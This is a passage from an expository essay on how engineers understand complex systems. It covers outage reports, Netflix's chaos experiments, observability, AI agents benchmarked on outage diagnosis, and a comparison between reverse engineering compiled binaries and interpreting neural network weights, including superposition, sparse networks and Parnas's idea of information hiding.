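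AWS had already had such failures. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an outage on September 20, 2015, the date of one of the metastable failures in Huang's survey. The failure ten years later was not identical, but EC2 still had no procedure for recovering when its leases collapsed.

The right-hand column of the table is easier to write after an outage than before it. Yuan and colleagues built a tool that looks for the three most obvious mistakes in error handlers and ran it on nine distributed systems. It reported 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and developers confirmed or repaired 143 of these 500 findings. The researchers calculated that the tool would have prevented more than 30 percent of the catastrophic failures. So a general check can prevent failures that nobody has foreseen, but developers must look through hundreds of findings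 without knowing which ones matter.

Engineers are also getting better at predicting when overload might become permanent. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulations to predict the conditions in which a service is vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) uses a simple model to predict whether a system has metastable states at all. Neither method requires engineers to identify the trigger, so the delivery company could learn that 800 orders a second is risky without knowing what will freeze its ordering service.

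By the five tests, the engineers at AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft failed to predict their outages but could explain them afterward. Published reports probably make engineers look better at explaining failures than they are. AWS publishes a summary only for events with a broad and significant impact, and only after it has closed the issue. Yuan and colleagues used failures that developers had confirmed and resolved, and Huang's team could include only incidents whose reports contained enough detail. Failures that nobody could explain and faults that someone caught before they did much harm are therefore likely to be missing from all this evidence.

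A company also decides how far its published explanation goes. AWS traces the October outage to an unusually slow Enactor, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that AWS never revealed exactly what slowed it.

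## Why do engineers run experiments on systems they built?

AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft learned what certain combinations of events would do when those events happened. Netflix's engineers deliberately cause some failures in the live service while customers are watching films. One of their early tools, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen virtual computers during working hours, when engineers are available to deal with the result.

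Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) named this practice in *Chaos Engineering* and defined it as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production (the version customers use). They argue that specifications and ordinary tests are not enough, because Netflix's engineers change code and settings hundreds of times a day, nobody can list every input the system might receive, and the company can't build a full copy of the system to test.

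### An experiment from prediction to result

A chaos experiment needs a number that shows whether the system as a whole is working. Netflix uses the number of videos that customers successfully start each second, which rises and falls in a regular daily pattern. The delivery company might use completed orders per second.

The engineers then predict that this number will hold up under a particular fault. Netflix has a service called bookmarks that remembers where each customer stopped watching. If it fails, customers should still be able to watch, though they may have to find their place again. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe how the company's software would test this prediction:

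1. It randomly assigns 1 percent of active users to a treated group and another 1 percent to a control group.
2. Bookmarks gets its requests from a group of 180 servers, so the software sets up two extra servers for each group of users, or about 1 percent of 180.
3. It marks the treated users' requests. Whenever a marked request needs bookmarks, the calling program gets an error instead.
4. Every second, it compares how many videos the two groups start. If the treated group does much worse, it ends the experiment early.

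Without the control group, a popular new series or a fault in the extra servers could look like an effect of the missing bookmarks. To limit the harm, experiments run only on weekdays from nine to five, and together they may affect at most 5 percent of the traffic in any region.

The bookmarks experiment is an illustration, but the team also reports a real one. The engineers added about 900 milliseconds of delay to calls from one service to another. In the treated group, many calls failed because no thread was free to handle them. A thread is a part of a running program that can wait for only one answer at a time, and Netflix gives each kind of call a pool of ten threads by default.

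The average number of busy threads is the number of calls per second multiplied by the seconds each call takes. With 50 calls a second (an invented figure), the pool behaves like this:

```
normal:        50 × 0.10 s =  5 threads
with delay:    50 × 1.00 s = 50 threads   (only 10 exist)
0.15 s limit:  50 × 0.15 s =  7.5 threads at most
```

The program's timeout, the limit on how long it waits for an answer, was far longer than almost any call normally took. Slow calls therefore kept their threads occupied, and the other calls got a standard substitute answer. The engineers shortened the timeout.

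The team's other experiments found more badly set timeouts, as well as services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. In one experiment, a service returned errors and the rest of the system kept working, but Netflix later had an incident in which all of that service's servers were missing from the company's internal directory, a failure the experiment hadn't simulated. Faults that affect few customers are also hard to detect. If a brand of television that accounts for 0.1 percent of viewing stops working completely, video starts fall by only 0.1 percent.

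### Choosing which faults to try

If 100 services can each be working or broken, there are 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Random experiments would mostly waste time, and experts' hunches cover only what the experts know. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, used Netflix's records to choose which experiments to run. Their method, lineage-driven fault injection, starts from a successful request and identifies what it depended on.

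Suppose the delivery app's records show that a customer's menu came from an app server and a menu cache. The method suggests breaking the cache. The customer still sees the menu, because the app server fetches it from a database instead, and the records now show two ways to produce a menu:

```
app server + menu cache
app server + menu database
```

The menu can fail to appear only if faults break both ways of producing it. The method therefore never calls for breaking the cache alone again, and the next experiment might break the cache and the database together. Each experiment either finds a failure that customers would notice or reveals a backup, which rules out many other experiments.

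Alvaro's team applied this to the requests that load the Netflix app when a customer opens it. After just under 200 experiments, they had covered the possible failures and found 11 new critical ones that could stop people from streaming. Several required a combination of faults.

"Covered" applies only to which services fail, and only to the backups the method had discovered. It doesn't include the order of events, which the race condition that emptied DynamoDB's directory entry depended on. Alvaro and Andrus list the order of events as future work in *monkeys in lab coats ii*, the slides for a talk about the project.

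### Do these experiments make services more reliable?

The 11 failures are good evidence that experiments find weaknesses, but the evidence that companies that run them have fewer outages is mostly testimony. Basiri's team reports that Chaos Monkey succeeded because all Netflix engineers now design their services to survive the loss of a server. That is plausible, but the team ran the program itself and gives no outage figures from before and after.

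*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 articles by practitioners on chaos engineering and found that 32 came from vendors' websites. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2025) summarizes 11 earlier studies, including company reports, tests of new tools and literature reviews. It lists none that compares outages at companies with and without the practice. Such a comparison would be difficult because a company that experiments on its live service probably takes other precautions too.

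Owotogbe's team also examined 1,275 public code projects that use chaos engineering tools. Of the faults these projects inject, 45 percent affect the network and 30 percent shut down a server or program. Only 2.6 percent are faults inside the application itself, such as an unexpected error in its code. But at one large cloud service, errors in code and configuration caused 39.5 percent of serious incidents, according to a study by Ghosh and colleagues. Injected network faults can imitate some of these errors, because a service with a bug often appears slow or broken to its callers, but they can't imitate a bug that makes a service promptly return the wrong price.

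### Tracing a slowdown

An experiment is of little use if engineers can't see what happened. Observability is how well they can work out a running system's internal state from the records it produces. These records include measurements collected over time, such as processor load or orders per second; logs, which are dated messages about particular events; and traces, which each follow one request through every service that handles it. The first server gives the request an identification number, and each later service records that number with the times it started and finished handling the request.

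Suppose that at 6:10 one evening, one order in 50 at the delivery company begins to take three seconds instead of 0.4. The average rises only from 400 to 452 milliseconds, so an engineer could easily overlook it. A measurement of the slowest orders shows the problem clearly, and the engineer compares a trace of a slow order with an ordinary one:

| Step | Ordinary order | Slow order |
|---|---|---|
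| Look up prices | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| Apply vouchers | 40 ms | 2,640 ms |
| Charge card | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| Total | 400 ms | 3,000 ms |

The engineer searches the voucher service's logs for the slow order's number and finds that the order spent 2.6 seconds waiting for a database connection. Another measurement shows that all ten connections are sometimes busy at once. The version history lists a change, released at 6:08, that checks with the customer's employer about vouchers from business accounts. The engineer reads the new code and sees that the program keeps its database connection while it waits for the employer's computer to reply. When the engineer undoes the change, the slow orders stop.

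This only works if the records exist. Storing a trace of every request is expensive, so companies with heavy traffic often keep only a sample. If the delivery company kept one trace in 1,000 and the slowdown affected only 20 orders, it would have a 98 percent chance of missing all of them. It could instead keep all the slow traces, but it would have to record every order until it knew whether that order was slow.

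Records can also be wrong or incomplete. Alvaro's team found Netflix applications that reported success when the customer saw an error. Some injected faults broke the error reporting along with the request, so the team had to treat a missing report as a failure. A backup doesn't appear in any trace until the system has to use it. In the delivery app, even a complete set of traces from ordinary evenings would not show that menus can come from the database.

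### AI systems that diagnose outages

Researchers now test whether AI agents can diagnose system failures. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents access to measurements, logs and traces from live test systems, and to commands for changing those systems. Across 90 problems, the agents correctly diagnosed 38.1 to 72.6 percent and got the system working again in 40.4 to 78.5 percent, depending on the agent and its language model. Restoring a service doesn't always require knowing what went wrong, since undoing the latest change may be enough. The agents did much worse when the cause was in the hardware or operating system, and they tended to find only part of the problem when several things had gone wrong.

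Real failures seem to be harder to diagnose. The OpenRCA benchmark contains 68 gigabytes of records from 335 of them. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model in the original tests solved about 11 percent. Models have improved since, but according to *DataTrace* (2026), even strong ones still solve well under half. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) points out that OpenRCA doesn't provide the fault's start time or a period when the system was known to be healthy. That makes it harder than many other benchmarks, though engineers often don't have this information during an outage either.

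In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) made the conditions more hectic by injecting about 60 faults in an hour, so that around six were active at any time, and removing each after four to twelve minutes. An agent earned a third of the credit for connecting a fault to its alerts, a third for locating the cause and a third for a repair. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. An agent with full credit for the first two tasks and none for repairs would have scored 66.7, so the agents' slow repairs, which they almost never finished in time, explain only part of the shortfall. The alerts were also often ambiguous, with 39, 47 and 76 percent of them fitting more than one active fault in the three test applications. However, the researchers deliberately made faults more frequent than in a typical hour of real operation.

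These success rates can also overstate how much an agent understood. In Lyu (2026), *Cloud-OpsBench*, the best models identified the cause in 78 percent of cases on one test application and 68 percent on another. But in about three cases in ten, GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering all the evidence needed to confirm it. Some scoring methods also reward wrong answers. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a model that blamed a file upload failure on a vague "backend service, API, or database" problem, when the real cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic. The answer still scored highly because it shared words such as "file upload" and "users" with the correct one.

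### Do engineers know their systems only as scientists know nature?

Chaos engineering uses predictions, treated groups and controls, much as biology and medicine do. If engineers need such methods to learn what their own system does, one could argue that they know it only from the outside, as a scientist knows nature. Netflix engineers Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues (2017) come close to saying this in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments*, where they write that a chief architect "cannot hold all of the system's moving parts in their head". Engineers are in one respect worse off than scientists, since Netflix has to keep repeating its experiments as its engineers change the system, whereas a physicist's measurement of gravity stays valid.

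The reply is that engineers have advantages over biologists. They can read the parts of a system, add a measurement wherever they like, replay events and confirm an explanation in the code. Netflix's experience supports some of these claims more than others.

Engineers can find some faults just by reading. To plan its experiments, the Netflix team collected the timeout settings of many services on one page, and it found some that contradicted each other before anyone had run an experiment. For example, a program might wait one second for a call that was allowed to take four. But Netflix also runs programs from partners, and it doesn't always have their source code.

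Adding a measurement to one program is usually easy, but adding one everywhere takes longer. At Netflix, a new version of a shared library can take many months to reach every service. Replaying a request is harder still. Alvaro's team wanted to repeat the same request with different faults, but the stored data kept changing, each service changed versions on its own schedule, and a repeated request could itself change something. At the delivery company, for example, replaying an order might charge the customer again. The team therefore had to treat similar requests from different customers as the same request. Researchers who experiment on the internals of a trained network can also measure and replay, often more easily, so neither ability is unique to conventional software.

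The strongest part of the reply is that engineers can confirm an explanation in the code. After the experiment with the 900-millisecond delay, they could trace the failed calls to the size of the thread pool and the length of the timeout. They could read and change both settings, whereas physicists can only measure a constant of nature. Given those two settings and the number of calls per second, anyone at Netflix could have predicted the result by multiplication, but they needed the experiment to find out which of the system's many settings to use in the calculation.

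## Is reading trained weights like reading a program without its source code?

Netflix doesn't always have the source code of the partner programs it runs. Without it, anyone who wants to know how such a program works has to start from the binary, which contains the machine instructions but no comments and few of the original names. Security researchers call this reverse engineering. Researchers who study trained networks often use the same term for their own work, which starts from the weights instead of a binary.

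### What the compiler throws away

As a function in the language C, the delivery app's original tip calculation looks like this:

```
int tip_cents(int order_total, int tip_percent) {
    int tip = order_total * tip_percent / 100;
    if (tip > 10000) tip = 10000;   /* never more than $100 */
    return tip;
}
```

An optimizing compiler can turn it into ten instructions for the x86 chips in most PCs:

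```
imul  edi, esi
mov   edx, 10000
movsx rax, edi
sar   edi, 31
imul  rax, rax, 1374389535
sar   rax, 37
sub   eax, edi
cmp   eax, edx
cmovg eax, edx
ret
```

The names edi, esi, edx and eax refer to registers, the storage locations inside the processor (rax is a wider version of eax). The order total arrives in edi and the percentage in esi, and the first instruction multiplies them. The number 100 no longer appears because division is slow, so the compiler replaced the division by 100 with a multiplication by 1,374,389,535 and a right shift of 37 bits, which divides by 2^37. Near the end, cmp and cmovg apply the limit on tips.

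The binary still determines exactly what the program does. These instructions give 367 cents for a 15 percent tip on $24.50, so the app drops the half cent. In a larger program, the binary also preserves the order of the steps, the conditions, and which functions call which others. But it no longer shows that these numbers are tips or that they are in cents. Most types disappear too, so a customer record with a name, an address and a card number becomes a block of memory with values at certain distances from its start.

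A decompiler is a program that turns a binary back into something like source code. For this function, a good one might produce:

```
int FUN_00401130(int param_1, int param_2) {
    int iVar1 = (param_1 * param_2) / 100;
    if (10000 < iVar1) iVar1 = 10000;
    return iVar1;
}
```

This decompiler recognized the trick with the large number and restored the division, but it had to make up the names. A reader can predict the result for any order, including the negative tip from an oversized voucher, without knowing that the function involves tips.

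Many different source files compile to the same binary, so a decompiler can only guess at the lost names and comments. In *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*, Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2022) trained a model to guess variable names and types, and it chose the original types 75.8 percent of the time. Guessing works because programmers tend to handle similar things in similar ways. But a function that calculates a capped discount could contain the same ten instructions as the tip function, so if a model labeled the tip function "discount", the label would look just as convincing as the correct one.

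### How people read a binary

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to repeat a recent job while sharing their screens. Most were looking for vulnerabilities, and the rest mainly analyzed malware. The original jobs had taken from several hours to several weeks.

Most began with an overview. Fifteen of the 16 listed the text strings in the program and the library functions it called, since both often survive compilation. One ran the program and saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version. He then searched the binary for the pop-up's words, because he expected the license check to be nearby.

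Next, they skimmed the promising parts for familiar patterns. One found a function that counted from 0 to 51, next to a variable called "hold". He concluded that it handled a deck of cards for poker and stopped reading it. They then tested particular guesses, and 13 of them did so by running the program under conditions they chose. One suspected that a piece of malware used Blowfish, a well-known encryption method, so he downloaded a public version and ran both programs on a file of zeros to see whether the results matched. Another changed a piece of malware so that its check for whether someone was watching it always came back negative.

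The researchers didn't see any participant read more than 50 lines one by one. Fourteen of the 16 participants renamed variables as they worked out what each one was for, gradually replacing the lost names with their own. They usually wanted to answer one question about the program, such as whether an attacker could misuse it, and they left most of the binary unread. Participants chose which job to show, and they probably avoided jobs where they had failed.

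Even a small binary takes time to read. In a study that Votipka's team cites, people needed 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about decompiled malware with fewer than 150 lines. *RE-mind* (2022) recorded 72 people working on two unknown binaries for a total of 16,325 minutes, or almost four hours per person.

Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022), in *Decomperson*, set a stricter test of understanding. In a 24-hour competition, contestants had to write source code that compiled to exactly the same instructions as a given binary. The 23 programs, in five languages, averaged 65 lines. Of the 188 people who submitted code, 91 matched at least one program exactly, and together they matched all but one.

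The exception drew a fractal out of text characters. The winning team's version passed every behavioral test, but the team had explicitly initialized some values to zero, so the compiler assigned registers differently. Contestants often had this kind of trouble. Those who got the behavior right well before the end still spent about 40 percent of their time getting the compiler to produce the right instructions.

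An exact match proves that a contestant has captured everything the program does with any input. Such proof is hard to get for a program with source code, where researchers don't agree on how to measure comprehension. But a contestant who named the local variable for the tip "banana" could have received full marks, so the competition tested prediction and explanation but not knowledge of why a part exists. It was also easier than most real work, because the programs were tiny, the binaries still contained function names, and the contestants knew which compiler had produced them.

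### Language models as decompilers

*SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests eight methods that use language models to rebuild source code. The test set was 45,000 binaries, made by compiling 500 C functions for nine kinds of processor at five levels of optimization, with and without the names. The best method compiles and tests its own drafts, then corrects them. With it, 58 percent of the rebuilt functions gave the right outputs in tests, and 22 percent compiled to the original instructions. With the next best method, 35 percent gave the right outputs.

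All five of the better methods start from the output of an ordinary decompiler. The three that read the machine instructions directly scored between 3 and 7 percent. Scores also fell as optimization increased. When the researchers asked a model to rebuild programs in their original language in a single attempt, it succeeded with 47 percent of those in C but only 1 to 13 percent of those in C++, Go, Rust, Fortran or Ada.

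Results depend heavily on the test. *SK2Decompile* (2025), which introduced one of these methods, reports that about 70 percent of its rebuilt programs worked on one set of short programming exercises and 60 percent on another. Kohli's team measured 33 percent for the same method. The team tested functions from real projects, averaged the results over nine kinds of processor, and used a different ordinary decompiler from the one the method was trained with.

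The strongest commercial models might do better than 58 percent. Kohli's team ran the best method on an open model with 31 billion parameters, and in a separate experiment a larger model did better than a smaller one. But the models may have seen the original source code in training, because the 500 functions came from a public collection that is older than the models.

A language model can also produce fluent code that behaves slightly differently from the original. For example, a rebuilt tip function might round the half cent up, and an engineer couldn't tell from the code's style. Running the original binary on the same order would expose the mistake, because it gives 367 cents and the rebuilt function gives 368.

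### Olah's analogy

Chris Olah, whose remark about growing AI systems Amodei quoted, made the comparison with binaries in a short essay in June 2022. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, matches the two like this:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture (how the units are arranged and connected) |
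| Contents of memory | Activations (the numbers the units produce as the network runs) |
| Variable | A neuron, or a direction that represents a feature |

A neuron is one of the network's units, and a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car in a picture. Olah admits that the term "feature" is surprisingly hard to define satisfactorily.

His argument starts from the fact that nobody can learn what a network does by trying every possible input. The same is true of programs. The C function above has about 434 billion possible inputs if the percentage runs from 0 to 100, but ten instructions describe what it does with all of them. Reverse engineers succeed because they read the instructions instead of testing each input. The weights are also a finite description of what a network does with every input, so in principle researchers can read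 them too.

To do so, they first have to identify the variables. Olah points out that y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight measures how strongly one activation affects another, which means nothing until someone knows what the two activations represent. He therefore regards finding meaningful units as arguably the central task of interpretability research.

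The two kinds of work have much in common, since researchers and reverse engineers both guess what a part does and then interfere with it to test the guess. Much as the engineer disabled the malware's check, the Transluce researchers suppressed the positions associated with dates and Bible verses, and the model stopped claiming that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The network is sometimes easier to work with, because researchers who have a model's weights can normally run it as often as they like. One of Votipka's participants couldn't readily run his binary because it came from a cheap camera with unusual hardware.

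Olah expects interpretability to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program. He is encouraged that people can often eventually understand binaries as large as an operating system. But he gives no example, and Votipka's participants understood only the parts they needed.

### The clues that programmers leave

Reverse engineers benefit from working on programs that people designed. Numbers from 0 to 51 suggest a deck of cards because people play cards, and an engineer who recognizes an encryption method can compare the code with a public version. One participant in Votipka's study knew that his decompiler was wrong whenever it showed an endless loop, since "in programming, no one does anything all that odd".

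A trained network may not use methods a programmer would have thought of, because training reinforces whatever improves the answers. Anthropic's model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, so an analyst looking for the schoolbook method of carrying the one would not have found it.

Reverse engineers can also consult documentation. The processor's manual defines every instruction, and ten of the 16 participants looked up documentation of this kind or of the functions that a program called. If the delivery app calls a library function that charges a card, an analyst can learn a lot about the surrounding code from the function's name. A network's arithmetic is also fully defined, but the same multiplication and addition apply to every weight, and there is no manual in which to look up that a certain connection is there for closing quotation marks.

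Another difference is that a binary usually has an original source file somewhere. Burk's contestants could be certain they had succeeded because they knew what a perfect answer was. Nobody wrote a source file for a network's weights, so researchers who think they have decompiled part of a network have no original to compare their answer with. They must check it indirectly, by predicting what will happen when they change or remove parts of the network.

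These differences are partly a matter of degree. Malware writers often remove or scramble the clues, and analysts still manage to read the programs. A language model also has some labels, because its input is made of known words and each final score belongs to a known word. The steps between input and scores are harder to read, largely because of how networks store information.

### Many features in the same numbers

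A register can hold different values at different times. In the ten instructions above, edi holds the order total, then that total times the percentage, and finally a correction for negative numbers. But it holds only one of them at a time, and an analyst can tell from the instructions when the contents change.

A network would be easier to read if each neuron likewise stood for one thing. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, quotes Elhage and colleagues, who imagine an ideal image classifier in which one neuron responds only to red and another only to a dog's snout. Some real neurons come close, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons and letting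 the patterns overlap.

Two neurons are enough to show how this can work. Suppose they have to represent three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is Python code and whether it is a Bible verse. Each feature adds its own pair of numbers to the neurons' values:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Python code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bible verse | −0.5 | −0.87 |

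On a graph, these pairs are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To detect a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's value by the number in that feature's row, adds the two results and treats anything below zero as zero. If the text is Python code, the neurons have the values −0.5 and 0.87, and the later part calculates:

```
French:       −0.5 × 1    + 0.87 × 0     = −0.5  → 0
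Python code:  −0.5 × −0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87  ≈  1
Bible verse:  −0.5 × −0.5 + 0.87 × −0.87 ≈ −0.5  → 0
```

The network correctly detects Python and nothing else, so two neurons have stored three features. But features interfere when they occur together. For a Bible verse in French, both features come out at half strength. If all three features were present, they would cancel out and the network would detect none of them. This arrangement works well because hardly any text is French, Python and a Bible verse at once.

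Features interfere with one another much less in large networks. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, at most 10,000 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but any two directions chosen at random are very close to it. Their overlap is typically about 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the example. One active feature therefore disturbs the reading of another by about 1 percent. With 100 features active, the disturbances partly cancel and add up to about 10 percent. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, as long as only a small share of them are active at once.

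Superposition makes both neurons and weights hard to read. Examined alone, neuron 2 is positive for Python and negative for Bible verses, which makes no sense as a single variable. A weight that carries its value to the next layer affects how the network handles both Python and Bible verses. In an ordinary binary, an analyst rarely has to consider whether an order total is stored partly in the same bits as the customer's address.

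In 2022, Olah called neurons with several meanings "a really tricky problem". In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he wrote that he and his colleagues were focused on resolving the challenge of superposition. If researchers could find the right directions, they could treat those directions, instead of the neurons, as variables. They would still have to hope that what the network represents divides into separate features that people can understand. The DeepMind researcher questions the strongest form of this idea, and Olah noted that a network might use features that humans don't understand.

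### What researchers can explain so far

Anthropic used circuit tracing to explain how its model adds 36 and 59. Tracing a short prompt took hours, compared with 39 minutes for a short piece of decompiled malware, and gave only a partial account. A trace also shows only what the model did with one prompt, whereas decompiled code describes what a function does with every input. Researchers would have to trace many sums to learn whether the model always adds this way.

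OpenAI's sparse networks avoid part of the problem. Most of their weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and an analyst has fewer paths to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares the circuits in these networks, meaning the parts that perform a given task, with those in ordinary, dense networks that predict text about equally well. The researchers found each circuit by removing everything they could while the network still did the task. Averaged over their tasks, the circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller.

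The factor of 16 applies to simple tasks that the researchers chose. It also depends on how accurate a circuit has to be, because a more accurate one needs more connections. The sparse networks are different from the ones that companies sell, so explaining one doesn't automatically explain the other. The researchers tried to connect the two by training a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. If the translation is good, an analyst can follow a computation in the sparse network and see what corresponds to it in the dense one.

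Reverse engineers have a similar advantage with some binaries. Code that a compiler hasn't optimized follows the source more closely, and Kohli's team found that it was easier to decompile. But reverse engineers who receive an optimized binary have to work with it, just as researchers who want to understand a commercial model have to work with the model they are given.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense networks. The researchers tested their method on a sparse network trained on code, on a sparse and a dense network trained on simple stories, and on Pythia-70m, a small dense language model.

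The paper also says that a large fraction of all the weights in sparse networks can be explained. That fraction includes the zeros, which have no effect and make up most of the weights, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The result for the nonzero weights is more informative, since it suggests that people can read some networks connection by connection, much as they read a binary instruction by instruction. But someone can know what each connection does without understanding the whole network. An analyst who looked up all ten instructions of the tip function would know that the program multiplies, shifts and compares, but might not realize that it divides by 100. In dense networks, one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so the researchers expect that a method like theirs will need better units than individual weights.

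### A neuroscientist looks at a video game chip

Researchers who find a pattern inside a network still need to know whether it explains anything. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502 processor, whose workings they already knew. The Apple I and Commodore 64 home computers used this chip, and Atari's video game console used an almost identical one.

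They could do this because the group Visual6502 had already reverse-engineered the chip completely. The group removed the casing with hot sulfuric acid and photographed the silicon through a microscope. It then used software and manual labeling to work out how 3,510 transistors, the chip's tiny switches, were connected. The reconstruction is good enough to run the original games in a simulation. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

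Neuroscientists learn what a brain area does by studying what people and animals can no longer do after it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still displayed its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. But each of another 186 stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors perform basic operations such as addition, and their effect on a game depends on which operations the game uses as it starts. A neuroscientist who saw only the test results might wrongly conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

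The other methods did little better. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although they had no direct connection with it. The average activity in each region of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were only a side effect of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction. Another method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. Some of these correctly matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it, but they didn't reveal how the chip carries out a program.

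None of these methods produced the description that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers from the registers to a circuit that adds them, and stores the result. The simulation recorded everything, so lack of data wasn't the reason.

Interpretability researchers who find a neuron that becomes active for Bible verses have the same kind of evidence as Jonas and Kording had about the transistors that responded to brightness. Deleting part of a network shows that a task needs that part, but not what the part does. OpenAI's work on quotation marks is more convincing because the researchers isolated a single task, showed that the circuit could do it alone, and described what its connections do. Jonas and Kording thought their own experiments would have worked better if they had been able to isolate one computation and had known what to look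 for, such as a circuit that adds.

The experiment is not a direct test of Olah's analogy. In his table, the chip corresponds to a network's architecture, and the games' code corresponds to the weights. All three games ran on the same transistors, so most of the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall was in their code, which Jonas and Kording did not analyze. They also used classic methods and recorded only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing.

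Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their field's current approaches, so the experiment doesn't show that the chip is hard to understand. If researchers fail to understand a trained network, their methods may likewise be poor. But the chip had a clear organization to find, because a small team had designed it over a few years. A network may not have one, so a failed search doesn't show whether the methods are poor or the network lacks a clear organization.

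## What do programs have that trained weights lack?

Writers who contrast software with trained networks say programs are clearly organized, like the chip Jonas and Kording studied. They credit programs with one or more of three properties: authorship (somebody chose each part for a reason), modularity (the parts interact only through narrow, known connections), and locality (engineers can trace a behavior to a small part and change it there). Real codebases have less of all three than these writers assume, and trained networks have some modularity and locality.

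### Asking for a reason

When an engineer finds the $100 limit on tips, it makes sense to ask why it is there. The person who wrote it may have left years ago without explaining it, but they had a reason, and the engineer can try to find out what it was.

Copied code is a harder case. Suppose an engineer at the delivery company pastes in ten lines from a tutorial, including a 30-second timeout. The tutorial's author chose 30 seconds because the demonstration server was slow. The engineer doesn't know that reason, and it doesn't apply to the delivery app. A successor who assumes the number was chosen to suit the payment company will be wrong.

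Some behavior is accidental. Nobody decided that a driver should lose a dollar, even though somebody chose each line that leads to the negative tip. What the lines do together is therefore much less reliably intended than the lines themselves, and it is what people usually want to know about a large system. Knowing the purpose of each part still helps, because an engineer who knows what the tip code and the voucher code were for can tell that the lost dollar is a mistake.

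Nobody at the company typed the number 1,374,389,535 either. The compiler put it in the binary of the tip calculation. But anyone can check where it comes from, since it is 2^37 divided by 100, rounded up, and a compiler developer wrote the rule that produces such numbers. Code from a conventional code generator can also be traced to a rule that someone wrote, with one more step in between, but code written by an AI model has no such rule behind it.

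A trained weight has no reason of this kind behind its value. Suppose a weight starts at a random value of 0.0200, and four training steps shift it by +0.0003, −0.0011, +0.0002 and −0.0021, so that it ends at 0.0173. If the developers kept a log, they could show exactly how it got there. But the justification for each step is that the shift was expected to make the training text slightly more likely. The same justification applies to every other weight, so it doesn't explain what this one is for.

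Developers do make choices at a higher level. Amodei lists the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. A company that removes some kinds of text from the data, or trains a chatbot to decline certain requests, can give its reasons. If the chatbot then declines such a request, the company intended that, just as somebody intended the limit on tips. But nobody chose the mechanism inside the network that produces the refusal. So it can make sense to ask what a network's behavior is for, but usually not what a particular weight is for, unless researchers have found that the weight does something recognizable, and even then nobody put it there for that purpose.

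### Hiding decisions

The classic account of modularity in software is by Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. His example is a program that makes an index. It takes lines of text, moves the first word of each line to the end again and again, and lists all the resulting versions alphabetically. From "tip the driver" it produces:

```
driver tip the
the driver tip
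tip the driver
```

Parnas divided this program into modules in two ways. The usual way at the time was to give each step its own module, so that one read the text, one shifted the words, one sorted and one printed. All of them worked directly on the same tables in memory. In his alternative, each module hid one design decision from the others. For example, only the line storage module depended on how the program stored text, and the others had to call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 5.

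He then listed decisions that programmers were likely to change later, and compared which modules each change would affect:

| Decision that changes | Divided by steps | Divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into one unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of full copies | Shifting, sorting and printing | Shifting |
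| Sorting everything in advance | Sorting and printing | Sorting |

Parnas called the second method information hiding. In the delivery app, for example, only one module might depend on the fact that the app stores money in cents. If the company expands to a country whose currency has three decimal places, programmers change only that module.

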